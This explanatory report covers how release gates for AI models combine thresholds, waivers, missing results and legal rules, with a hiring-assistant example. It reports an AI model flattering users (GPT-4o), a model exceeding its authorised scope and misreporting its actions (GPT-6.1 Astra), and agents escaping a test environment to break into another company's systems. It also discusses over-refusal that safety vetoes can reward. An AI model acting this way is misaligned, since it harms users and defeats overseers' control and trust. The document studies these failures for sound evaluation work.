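When a decision combines gates with a weighted score, the gates can determine nearly all the outcomes. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates the maturity of AI agents with a weighted score, then caps the rating if the agent fails certain gates. The safety gate determined the final level for 20 of the software projects it rated, while the weighted score determined the level for only one. Loosening the safety gate by one point changed 13 final levels. People chose the gate thresholds by judgement, so their judgement affected the ratings far more than the weighting did.

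### False clearances and false blocks

The reasoning about comparisons between many groups also applies across gates. Suppose every gate requires proof of success, and a candidate is truly unfair but safe and secure. It has to pass the fairness gate to get out, and its chance of doing so is at most 5%, so:

P(release) = P(passes all three gates) ≤ P(passes the fairness gate) ≤ 5%

The same argument works for any candidate that misses at least one threshold, with any number of gates, whether or not the gates are independent. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test and usually credit the argument to Roger Berger. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), which covers experiments with several outcomes, notes that the test is conservative, meaning its actual error rate is generally below 5%. For example, a candidate that misses two thresholds would pass both gates at most 0.25%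 of the time if the gates are independent.

Some drug trials use the same logic. They have several co-primary endpoints, and the drug counts as effective only if it works on each one. *Clinical research and methodology* (2024) explains that this requirement keeps extra endpoints from raising the risk of a false positive. If success on any one endpoint were enough, every extra endpoint would be another chance to succeed by luck. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) gives an example with four endpoints, where a 2.5% false-positive rate for each leads to about a 10% chance of at least one false positive.

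The averaging rule does not protect a single threshold in this way. A candidate with true scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.75 has a true mean of 0.90, so it clears the bar of 0.85 almost every time. Running more tests makes it even more likely to pass.

The price of the all-must-pass rule is false blocks. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of passing each gate and the gates are independent, the chance that at least one of n gates blocks it is:

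1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 14% for three gates and 40% for ten.

Real gates are rarely independent. Two suites might share a grader, and an overly strict grader would then fail the same good candidate at both. If false failures always occurred at every gate together, a good candidate would face a 5% chance of being blocked, however many gates there were. If they never occurred at two gates together, the chance would be 15% for three gates and 50% for ten. The true figure lies between these extremes. The 5% limit on false clearances holds however much the gates' errors overlap, provided that each gate achieves it. A shared grader that misses most harmful answers can put several gates over that limit at once.

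The developer can reduce false blocks by collecting more data. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a product change after trying it on some users. The change must not make any "guardrail" metric worse by more than a set margin. The paper proves that the guardrail tests need no correction for false clearances, but that the developer must plan for a lower false-block rate at each test to control the overall rate.

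A simple way to do this is to split the permitted false-block rate equally among the gates. Suppose the hiring assistant's developer wants a good release candidate to pass all three gates at least 80% of the time. Each gate can then use a third of the 20% false-block allowance, so a good release candidate needs about a 93.3% chance of passing each one. In the earlier example with a true selection-rate ratio of 0.90, the fairness test would then need about 3,600 applications per group instead of 2,250.

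### A gate with five thresholds (March 2026)

The marketing assistant's gate is an all-must-pass rule with three verdicts: PROMOTE for a build that passes every measure, HOLD for a narrow miss, and ROLLBACK for outright rejection. Maiorano sets the ROLLBACK line at 70% of the threshold for every measure, although some failures are more serious than others. The threshold for attacks and harmful requests is 95%, so the ROLLBACK line is 66.5%. A build that mishandled 30% of these attacks and requests would only get HOLD, the same verdict as a build that fell slightly short on citations. Engineers would still have to review it.

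The published pseudocode also mistakenly treats a higher number as better for all five measures, including response time, so a gate built from it would favor slower assistants. All 38 builds responded within the 15-second limit, so the code as printed would have promoted none of them and rejected the nine fastest. The actual verdicts came from the system's own logs, so the working software presumably handles response time correctly.

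No run ended in HOLD, so the study provides no evidence about how well engineers handle borderline builds. To check the automated scoring, two people judged 60 individual answers without seeing the software's verdicts. One agreed with the software on 67% of the answers and the other on 63%. Corrected for chance, their agreement scores were 0.17 and 0.00, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

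Response time is part of the explanation. Of the 20 answers the software rejected, 16 were only too slow, which nobody could tell from the text. But a separate language-model judge also rejected nine of the 40 answers the software accepted, for problems such as invented product features. The gate's success scores therefore probably overstate the quality of the answers users would have read.

### A framework with three layers (August 2026)

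Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, extends that work to three sets of tests on the same system:

- Layer 1 asks a bank of prepared questions and applies nine gates.
- Layer 2 starts with a prepared question and has a language model improvise follow-ups, to test whether the assistant keeps track of the conversation.
- Layer 3 has a language model play customers with different personalities, who each try to get something done and may give up. It applies six gates, including one that requires at least 70% of these customers to reach their goals.

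A layer's verdict is PROMOTE if all its gates pass. Otherwise, it is HOLD if at least 60% of the individual tests pass and ROLLBACK if fewer do. The framework blocks the release if any verdict is ROLLBACK, allows it if all three are PROMOTE, and sends any other combination to engineers.

As written, this rule requires a PROMOTE from every layer, but it defines no gates for Layer 2 that could produce one. In the working pipeline, only Layer 1 was an automated gate, and even there the setting that stops a failed build was optional. The other two layers only produced reports that people could consider.

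The difference between the rule and the software mattered. Layer 1 produced 29 HOLDs and no ROLLBACKs in 83 runs. Layer 3's main test set produced one PROMOTE, 13 HOLDs and seven ROLLBACKs in 21 runs. A team that relied on the automated gate alone could have released builds that the simulated customers found very frustrating. In one case, the assistant correctly told a customer which option scored highest, but when asked to apply that option, it referred the customer to the settings panel.

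Maiorano argues from correlations that the layers catch different problems. The overall quality scores in Layers 1 and 3 had a correlation of −0.46 across the 21 pairs of runs. He attributes this mostly to the prepared questions getting harder while the team was fixing the problems that Layer 3 had found. Within a single run the correlations were close to zero, but this is weak evidence because prepared questions and simulated customers have no natural pairing. The types of failure are more convincing evidence. Layer 1 tests single answers, so it can't detect an assistant that forgets what the customer said two messages ago.

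The 60% rule applies regardless of which gate failed. Suppose a bank of 100 questions includes 15 attacks, and all 15 succeed while every other test passes. The pass rate is 85%, so the verdict is HOLD. The March design would have rejected this build outright, because its safety score would be zero.

The single PROMOTE in Layer 3 is also uncertain. The build passed 70% of its conversations, exactly the minimum, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 77%. This was the last of nine runs on the same day, with pass rates from 57% to 70%. The team was making fixes during this period, so the final build may have been better, but repeating the test also made it more likely that a run would reach 70% by chance.

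### A gate that counts missing evidence (October 2026)

The gate in *AGO AI Quality Gate* has four verdicts: promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". The team sets each check to "block", "review" or "observe", and a failed "observe" check never affects the decision.

The system works up from single test cases to the whole run:

1. A case with no results at all is not evaluable.
2. A case gets "block" if it fails a check that is set to block or is on a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data.
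3. Any other failure gives "manual review", unless the check is only set to observe. A case with no failures that matter gets "promote".
4. One blocked case blocks the entire run. If no case is blocked, a single case that needs review or is not evaluable sends the run to a person. (If every case is not evaluable, so is the run.) The run gets "promote" only if every case does.

The statistical comparison with the old version can't override a block.

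Under the paper's "no implicit pass" rule, missing evidence can lead to review but never to promotion. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because a case is "not evaluable" only if it has no results at all. Suppose the checks for tone and format pass, but the check for leaked data crashes without leaving a record. The case has two passes and no failures, so the formula promotes it. The rule therefore depends on every check leaving a record when it breaks. The system records some faults, including checks that time out and graders that return nonsense, but a new check that someone forgot to connect could leave no record.

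The rule is also very strict. If a leak detector wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 200 cases, and a single false alarm blocks the whole run.

The evaluation tested the gate's parts separately but never the complete gate. One experiment tested language-model judges on public data, and another simulated the statistical comparison. In the simulation, the "decision-grade" policy blocked or sent to review 24% to 49% of unchanged versions, which is a lot of work for no benefit to users. It released 72% to 99% of the versions that had truly improved, with the highest rates on the largest test sets. A "balanced" policy released 30% to 44% of versions that had got worse, about the same as a simple comparison of pass rates. The policies differed only in whether a 40% or a 50% risk of a decline triggered a review.

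Those release rates apply to the statistical test alone. Each simulated case had an 80% to 90% chance of passing, so all the cases would pass only about 5% of the time in a run of 20, and less than 0.1% of the time in a run of 50. Under the system's own rule for a whole run, the complete gate would therefore have sent nearly every simulated version to a person, including the improved ones. This may suit a consulting firm that reviews each result anyway.

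### Harms with a price and harms with a limit

All three designs leave open which failures should veto a release. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose deciding this by whether anyone can put a defensible price on the harm. A mistaken refund can be priced but a severe medical error can't, and adding a severity score to a sum of money would produce a number with no meaningful unit.

Priced harms go into a calculation of net value:

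net value = U − λ × (running costs + retries + human review + Σ pₖLₖ)

U is the average value of correctly completed requests, pₖ is the probability of failure k, Lₖ is the damage it does, and λ converts costs into units of value. Each harm without a price gets a fixed limit instead:

pₖ ≤ εₖ

The limits come first, and net value only ranks the systems that meet all of them.

Suppose one version of the hiring assistant has a net value of $1.40 per application, and another has a net value of $1.60 because it wastes less of the recruiters' time. The more valuable version leaks an applicant's personal data once in 1,000 applications, and the limit is once in 10,000, so it can't be released, however much recruiter time it saves. If both versions met the limit, the developer would choose the one worth $1.60.

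This combines an all-must-pass rule with an averaging rule and uses each sensibly. Abbas and colleagues also say that harms to people who did not accept the risk should be limited by default, and job applicants fit that description well. They want each limit to hold for every affected group as well as on average, because a system could meet an average limit while failing one group much more often than others.

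The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. Its approach would require a lot of evidence, because the developer would need about 30,000 clean tests per group to support a limit of one in 10,000. Abbas and colleagues concede that the prices and limits are value judgements, and they argue that the company running the system should not set them alone.

### The order of the gates

The order of the gates doesn't change an all-must-pass verdict, but it does change the cost if the developer stops at the first failure. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of two independent suites, and f₁ and f₂ the chances that the candidate fails them. The expected cost of running suite 1 first is:

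c₁ + (1 − f₁) × c₂

Comparing this with the opposite order shows that suite 1 should go first if c₁ ÷ f₁ is smaller than c₂ ÷ f₂. The first suite should therefore be the one that costs less relative to its chance of finding a failure. Suppose a security suite costs $3,000 and the candidate has a 30% chance of failing it, while a fairness suite costs $500 and the candidate has a 10% chance of failing it. Running fairness first costs $3,200 on average, compared with $3,350 for running security first. Maiorano's August pipeline applies the same idea by running a small, fast set of tests before the full one.

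If the developer intends to repair a candidate that fails one suite, it's usually better to finish the other suites before deciding what to change. A developer who stops after a fairness failure could miss a security failure and choose a fairness repair that makes it worse. Stopping early makes more sense for screening several possible repairs.

### Missing results

A rule that every gate must pass also has to cover gates with no result. Maiorano's readiness harness drops the missing score and rescales the other weights, which can give a team a higher score for skipping a test. The build that broke the policy every time would score 0.85 with the policy test included and a perfect 1.00 without it. The harness lists the missing measures next to the score, but a manager may look only at the score.

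The opposite approach is to treat a missing result as a failure. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) does this for releases of AI agents, so missing evidence blocks the release even if every quality score looks strong. This is safer, but it can penalise bad record-keeping. In *AgentStripes*, 22 gate ratings across 15 projects were missing because the judges did not have the right material. In every case, the project's release contained the material, but nobody had put it in the judges' file.

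A missing result should block the release until someone gets it, and it should be recorded separately from a failed test so that the developer knows whether to repair the model or find the missing result.

Some tests don't apply to every model. A hiring assistant that only reads text, for example, doesn't need an image-safety test. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which is about permitting individual actions by AI agents, counts an omitted gate as passed only if the current policy records where the exemption applies and why. The same requirement would work for releases and would stop a team from declaring an inconvenient test irrelevant on launch day.

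### Waivers

A waiver is a recorded decision to release a candidate despite a failed gate. Having no legitimate way past a faulty gate causes problems, even though waivers seem to defeat the purpose of a blocking gate. *IACDM* (2026), which describes a method for developing software with AI, reports that a gate meant to check for evidence of successful tests blocked four projects whose tests had all passed, because it could not read the test output. The developers found workarounds, which the paper calls a "rational response" to a gate that was wrong and offered no way forward.

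Workarounds are worse than waivers because they leave no record. But waivers also have a measurable cost. Suppose the gates stop 95% of candidates that miss a threshold, and managers waive one block in five. The chance of releasing such a candidate rises from 5% to:

5% + 0.20 × 95% = 24%

A developer who advertises a 5% error rate should therefore count the waivers as well.

What looks like a waiver request may be a claim that the gate made a mistake, as in the four blocked projects. In that case, the developer should fix the gate and run it again, which requires no exception. If the developer accepts that the candidate fails but wants to release it anyway, perhaps because the version in use is even worse, someone must decide whether the harm is acceptable.

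Whoever reviews a borderline build should not belong to the team with the launch date, but in both of Maiorano's release designs the engineering team reviews its own. For the hiring assistant, an independent reviewer could grant a waiver for a small miss on over-refusal, because the harm falls on the recruiters who use the product. The harm from waiving the fairness gate would fall on applicants, so the developer should either need the agreement of someone who represents them or be unable to get a waiver.

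Some designs don't allow waivers for certain failures. The fixed list in *AGO AI Quality Gate* rules them out for the automatic verdict, although consultants still make the final decision. *Trust Is Not a Score* is stricter about the actions its system controls. A good score on an optional measure can't cancel a failed gate, and even after a human reviewer approves an action, the system checks all the gates again before carrying it out.

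If a developer allows waivers, each one should state the exact candidate, the failed gate, the score, the reason, the person responsible and an end date. Otherwise the exception may carry over to the next version, and after a few releases people may forget that the gate was meant to block a release.

### Vetoes that reward refusal

One objection to safety, security and fairness vetoes is that a useless model can pass them all. If the hiring assistant refuses every request and shortlists nobody, it never writes anything harmful, and no attack gets it to do anything. It also selects men and women at the same rate, zero. The selection-rate ratio is then 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, but a carelessly written script might count it as a pass.

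This is a serious problem because the pressure towards refusal also exists in real models, as the *aiXamine* scores suggest. It comes more from the choice of tests than from the all-must-pass rule, since the same useless assistant would also get a perfect average across safety, security and fairness. If the developer added usefulness as a fourth score with equal weight, the assistant would score 0 on it and still average 0.75.

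To fix this, the developer can add separate gates for usefulness and over-refusal, each of which can block release. The hiring assistant might have to shortlist at least 90% of clearly qualified applicants and refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests from recruiters. The developer should also compare refusal rates between groups of users.

The usefulness measure also needs care, because a gate based on value per dollar could bring back the reward for doing almost nothing. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that correctly completes 20% of requests at $0.01 each with one that completes 90% at $0.10, where every correct completion is worth $1. Dividing value by cost gives 20 for the first system and 9 for the second. Subtracting cost from value gives $0.19 and $0.80, which matches what a customer would choose.

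Each extra gate increases the chance of blocking a good candidate. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of passing each gate, and the gates are independent, it would fail 23% of the time with five gates instead of 14% with three. The developer can offset this with larger tests, or use fewer gates by letting only the most important measures block a release and making the other evaluations report-only.

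## What developers and laws treat as blocking

Few developers publish a full list of the tests that can stop a release. The clearest account from a large company is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company tested an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and which tests could have blocked its release. OpenAI had released the update in April 2025 and withdrawn it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

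### The GPT-4o update (April 2025)

At the time, OpenAI's review of a new ChatGPT model included these evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | mostly direct harm by malicious users | blocking |
| Further tests of misbehaviour | hallucination and deception | mostly to track progress |
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | a proxy for how useful the model is |
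| "Vibe checks" | experts' impressions after long use | evidence to weigh |
| A/B tests | how a small group of users responded to the new version | evidence to weigh |

Potential frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, also went through red-teaming and tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons.

The offline evaluations of the update looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

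Those signals were weak evidence for this change because the update's training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a new reward, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model trained on their approval will do well on a test of approval even as its advice gets worse.

The update also combined several changes, including the new reward and better use of memory, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

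The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reported in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many users to the problem.

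OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as formal reasons to block a launch. It did not include fairness between groups among these reasons. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to block a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good.

A gate that relies on judgement can catch a problem nobody has written a test for, as the vibe checks nearly did here. It is also easier to override. OpenAI published no threshold for how worried the testers must be, so people who want to launch can argue, after seeing the results, that a model feeling "slightly off" is not enough to block the release.

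### GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026)

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The company had planned to launch the model in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

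Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one for each behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. These articles all draw on the same newspaper report and the same official's statements, so they don't confirm one another.

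The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. If the hiring assistant can't open an applicant's CV, a lazy assistant skips the applicant, while an overreaching one searches the recruiter's private email for another copy. Training that rewards finishing the job could easily push a model from the first behaviour towards the second.

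OpenAI did not let the improvement on laziness make up for the losses on scope and honesty. That decision would fit a rule that a model must pass every test, but a committee weighing the results against each other could have reached it too. OpenAI gave no scores or thresholds. The comparison with the predecessor suggests a relative limit, though OpenAI may also have had an absolute one.

Timing may also have influenced the decision. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. CBS News reports that, days before the announcement, OpenAI also disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies. These incidents made a model that exceeds its authority especially hard to launch in October. Outsiders can't tell whether the same scores would have blocked it a year earlier.

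In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress. By September 2026, a model's inaccurate reports about its own work had helped stop a major launch, which is consistent with the promise the company made after the GPT-4o update.

### Google DeepMind's launch thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) repeats the child-safety wording from the Gemini 3 Pro card. The company again reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" written by expert teams, and again publishes neither the thresholds nor the scores. Child safety is the only content-safety test in the card that the company describes as a condition of launch.

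The other automated safety results are changes from Gemini 3 Pro: +0.10% for text conversations, +0.11% for conversations in several languages and −0.33% for answers about images. The first two are probably small losses and the third a small improvement, because Google DeepMind puts "non-egregious", its label for losses, next to the two positive figures. The Gemini 3 Pro card follows the same pattern. However, the company introduces the figures as changes in performance, which would make the image result a loss.

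Google DeepMind also writes that the new model outperforms the old one "across both safety and tone". If two of the three safety scores got slightly worse, the safety part of that claim holds only if the scores are averaged, so that the gain on images offsets the two losses. Changes this small could also be noise.

Readers can't work out an absolute level of safety by adding up the changes from one card to the next. The company keeps revising its tests, and it warns that each card's results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A series of small losses like the hiring assistant's would therefore be hard to detect from outside.

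Neither card gives a fairness result. Their safety policies ban hate speech, such as dehumanising members of a protected group, but hate speech tests score one answer at a time, so they can't replace a fairness suite.

Google DeepMind uses two thresholds for severe risks. The higher one, a critical capability level, is the point at which a model without safeguards could greatly increase the risk of severe harm. The lower one, an alert threshold, gives early warning. Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so the company ran extra tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model showed stronger cyber skills than before, but the company judged that it was still below the critical level. Crossing an alert threshold therefore leads to more testing but does not by itself stop a release.

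Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored so that 1 matches a human reference solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google DeepMind reports that the average is still below the alert threshold but does not say what the threshold is, so here too the distance to it is unknown.

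### Apertus 1.5 and its manual evaluation

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a "blocking manual evaluation" of every candidate. A single risk that is both likely and severe can stop the release.

The evaluation is designed for a model that anyone can download. Users can train an open model to stop refusing, so counting refusals would reveal little about what criminals could do with it. The team therefore removes the refusals from a copy of each candidate model and checks that copy for dangerous knowledge. These copies produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons of mass harm. None of the recipes examined contained enough information for someone to build the weapon at home, and none added to what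 is already on the web.

Testers covered nine areas, including cyberattacks, sexual abuse, health advice and false claims about private people. Three outside bodies also had early access: a security company, the Swiss defence ministry's cyber campus and a government laboratory that specialises in chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The project's safety and security lead then wrote a recommendation to inform the release decision. The criteria are secret because they could help attackers, though the team offers its review on request.

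The gate has no published numerical threshold, and in at least two areas Xu and colleagues decided by comparing the candidates with other commonly used open models. In English, German, French and Italian, the candidates consistently warned users about harmful health advice and nearly always refused to confirm an invented lawsuit against a real person. They did both less reliably in Serbian, which has far less training data. The team decided not to block the release because the candidates still did better than the other models.

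That argument is reasonable if people would otherwise use a worse model. But Serbian speakers got less protection than German speakers, which is the kind of gap a fairness suite measures. The team treated the evidence as a safety result and compared it with other models' results, so the difference between the two groups never had to stay within a limit.

The project relied on two automated benchmarks to measure bias, BBQ and ToxiGen. ToxiGen uses statements about minority groups to test whether a model recognises hateful language. The larger model's BBQ score rose from 68.6% in the previous generation to 80.5%, and its ToxiGen score rose from 62.5% to 86.8%. Both were among the three safety benchmarks that the developers consulted while adjusting the models' behaviour, so the gains may partly reflect tuning to the tests. The project held back most of its other safety benchmarks from development,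 which avoids this problem.

Several poor results did not stop the release:

- Jailbreaks written by people succeeded against the smaller model 31.5% of the time, compared with 1.3% for direct harmful requests.
- On a difficult set of mostly harmless prompts, the smaller model refused 81.5% and the larger one 67.6%. Xu and colleagues caution that some of these prompts deserve a refusal.
- Toxicity in a multilingual test rose from 4.7% to 7.9% for the smaller model and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the larger one.
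- The team did not finish integrating a benchmark on how people relate to the model in time, and released the models without it.

The project therefore has a gate that can block a release and a much longer list of report-only evaluations, and it is unusually open about which is which. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability, which explains why they could accept a high jailbreak rate. The same rate would be far more serious for a more capable model.

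### Policies for severe risks

Large AI companies have also published policies that set out when a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine, though not exactly the same ones, include conditions for halting deployment.

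A capability threshold works differently from a limit on harmful answers. Crossing it doesn't mean that the model has failed. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in biology, for instance, could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI can still release it, but only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The rule is:

block if (capability ≥ threshold) and (safeguards are not sufficient)

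The second condition needs judgement. A company can measure how much a model knows about viruses, but it also has to decide how often it will accept attackers getting past the safeguards. Most of the policies describe the capability in words, though METR names xAI and Magic as the exceptions that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only two of the twelve policies name discrimination among their risks. Cohere's includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at-scale". METR lists neither company among those with capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment. NVIDIA has conditions for halting development, but METR's comparison does not tie them to a fairness score.

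METR's comparison dates from December 2025 and uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. That version sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and also discusses cyberattacks.

Anthropic publishes more about bias than Google DeepMind does. The system cards for its Claude 4.5 models report results for BBQ and political even-handedness, alongside tests involving harmful requests and attacks on AI agents. The cards state no minimum score for either bias measure.

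### Why fairness is missing

The developers' documents can be compared on the points that matter for a release gate:

| Developer | What can stop a release | Published pass mark | Who decides | Stated fairness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | safety tests, weak safeguards for severe risks and, since 2025, behaviour problems | none for behaviour | the company | none |
| Google DeepMind | child-safety thresholds and severe risks | none for child safety | the company, after internal reviews | none |
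| Anthropic | weak safeguards for severe risks | capabilities described in words | the company | none |
| Apertus | any likely and severe risk found by the testers | none | the project, advised by its safety lead | none |

None of the four developers has publicly committed to blocking a release over a difference between groups, though any of them may have an unpublished fairness gate.

One practical reason is that a general-purpose model has no single selection rate, because it might shortlist applicants for one customer and write poems for another. The developer of the hiring assistant knows the task, the outcome and the people affected, so it can much more easily define a ratio and a floor.

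But this doesn't justify having no fairness gate for the underlying model. Its developer could set a maximum difference in refusal rates between groups of users, and run paired tests on a few common uses, such as ranking CVs. The results would not certify every product built on the model, but the safety tests that already block releases don't either. If developers leave all fairness testing to customers, thousands of companies will have to find the same bias separately, and many won't test for it.

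### What the law demands

Laws can fill part of this gap. The table covers the main rules that could apply to the hiring assistant, its underlying model or the organisation using it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Is there a required score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | mainly the provider | risk management, data checks, accuracy and security | the provider sets it |
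| California's Senate Bill 53 | large frontier developers | a published policy on catastrophic risks | the developer sets it |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | employers and employment agencies | a yearly independent bias audit | no |
| US Uniform Guidelines on employee selection | employers | evidence that tests with an adverse impact are valid | four-fifths, as a rule of thumb |
| White House memorandum M-25-21 | federal agencies | testing and an impact assessment before use | no |

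### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 10 sets rules for the data used to train and test the system, and requires the provider to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take measures to reduce them. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against attacks such as poisoned training data.

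These duties are cumulative. A system with excellent security under Article 15 can still fail Article 10 because its data is biased, so the law resembles an all-must-pass rule. Article 9 similarly requires the remaining risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall remaining risk.

The Act requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider must therefore choose its thresholds before testing, but the Act does not set their values. A provider could use a selection-rate ratio of 0.80 or another measure if it can defend the choice as appropriate to the system's purpose. Article 10 is mainly about data, so a provider might study only its training data and never measure the shortlist. However, the provider's duty to manage risks to fundamental rights is a strong reason to test the outputs too.

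For hiring systems, the provider carries out the required assessment itself before putting the system on the market, and no outside body has to approve the scores. Authorities can intervene later and can fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the provider will often be the first to judge whether a repair is substantial.

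These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. These articles are therefore not yet a legal gate for a company that releases a hiring assistant in October 2026, though EU anti-discrimination and data protection laws already apply.

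### Thresholds that companies must set for themselves

California's Senate Bill 53 covers a much narrower set of harms. The part METR quotes requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law defines such risks by events like the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, so unfair shortlists would not qualify, however many people they affected.

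The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

Neither text sets the number, but Senate Bill 53 requires a developer that publishes a framework to follow it. This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they publish, and possibly to keep the wording vague, because a regulator can more easily enforce a precise threshold than a promise to keep risks acceptable.

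### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 bans an employer or employment agency from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

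This law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.40 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, but an employer without an audit can't use even a perfectly fair tool. Having an audit is therefore a blocking condition, while its result is report-only. Rejected applicants could still cite a bad result in a discrimination case.

The audit normally uses real applicants' records, but the hiring assistant's fairness gate uses paired applications, so the assistant could pass one and do badly on the other.

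Many tools can fall outside the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human decisions. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human conclusions. A recruiter who treats the shortlist as one of several equally weighted factors may not need an audit.

### The four-fifths rule

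The hiring assistant's floor of 0.80 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection method disadvantages that group.

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer faced with evidence of adverse impact can defend the method by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The employer would therefore have to justify using an assistant with a ratio of 0.75, but the ratio would not automatically make the assistant illegal.

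A ratio above 0.80 isn't a guarantee either. The guidelines recognise that a smaller difference can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The repaired hiring assistant shortlisted 300 of 1,000 men and 258 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.86. If these were separate real applicants, the standard test would give:

z = (0.300 − 0.258) ÷ √[0.279 × 0.721 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 2.1

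Here 0.279 is the selection rate for everyone combined, and 0.721 is the rejection rate. A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The repaired version would pass the developer's gate and still show a statistically significant disadvantage for women. Conversely, a low ratio based on only a few applicants may not show adverse impact.

The US Supreme Court has also rejected a kind of averaging. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test as the first step in choosing supervisors. About 54% of black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted about 23% of the black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this final result made up for the test's effect. The Court disagreed, because the law protects the individuals whom the test had excluded. An employer whose software produces an unfair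 shortlist therefore can't rely on recruiters to balance the totals later.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which covers practices that disadvantage a group even without proof that anyone intended to discriminate. Job applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal that law. A developer therefore has less reason to expect a federal investigation than it did in 2024, but its customers still face a legal risk.

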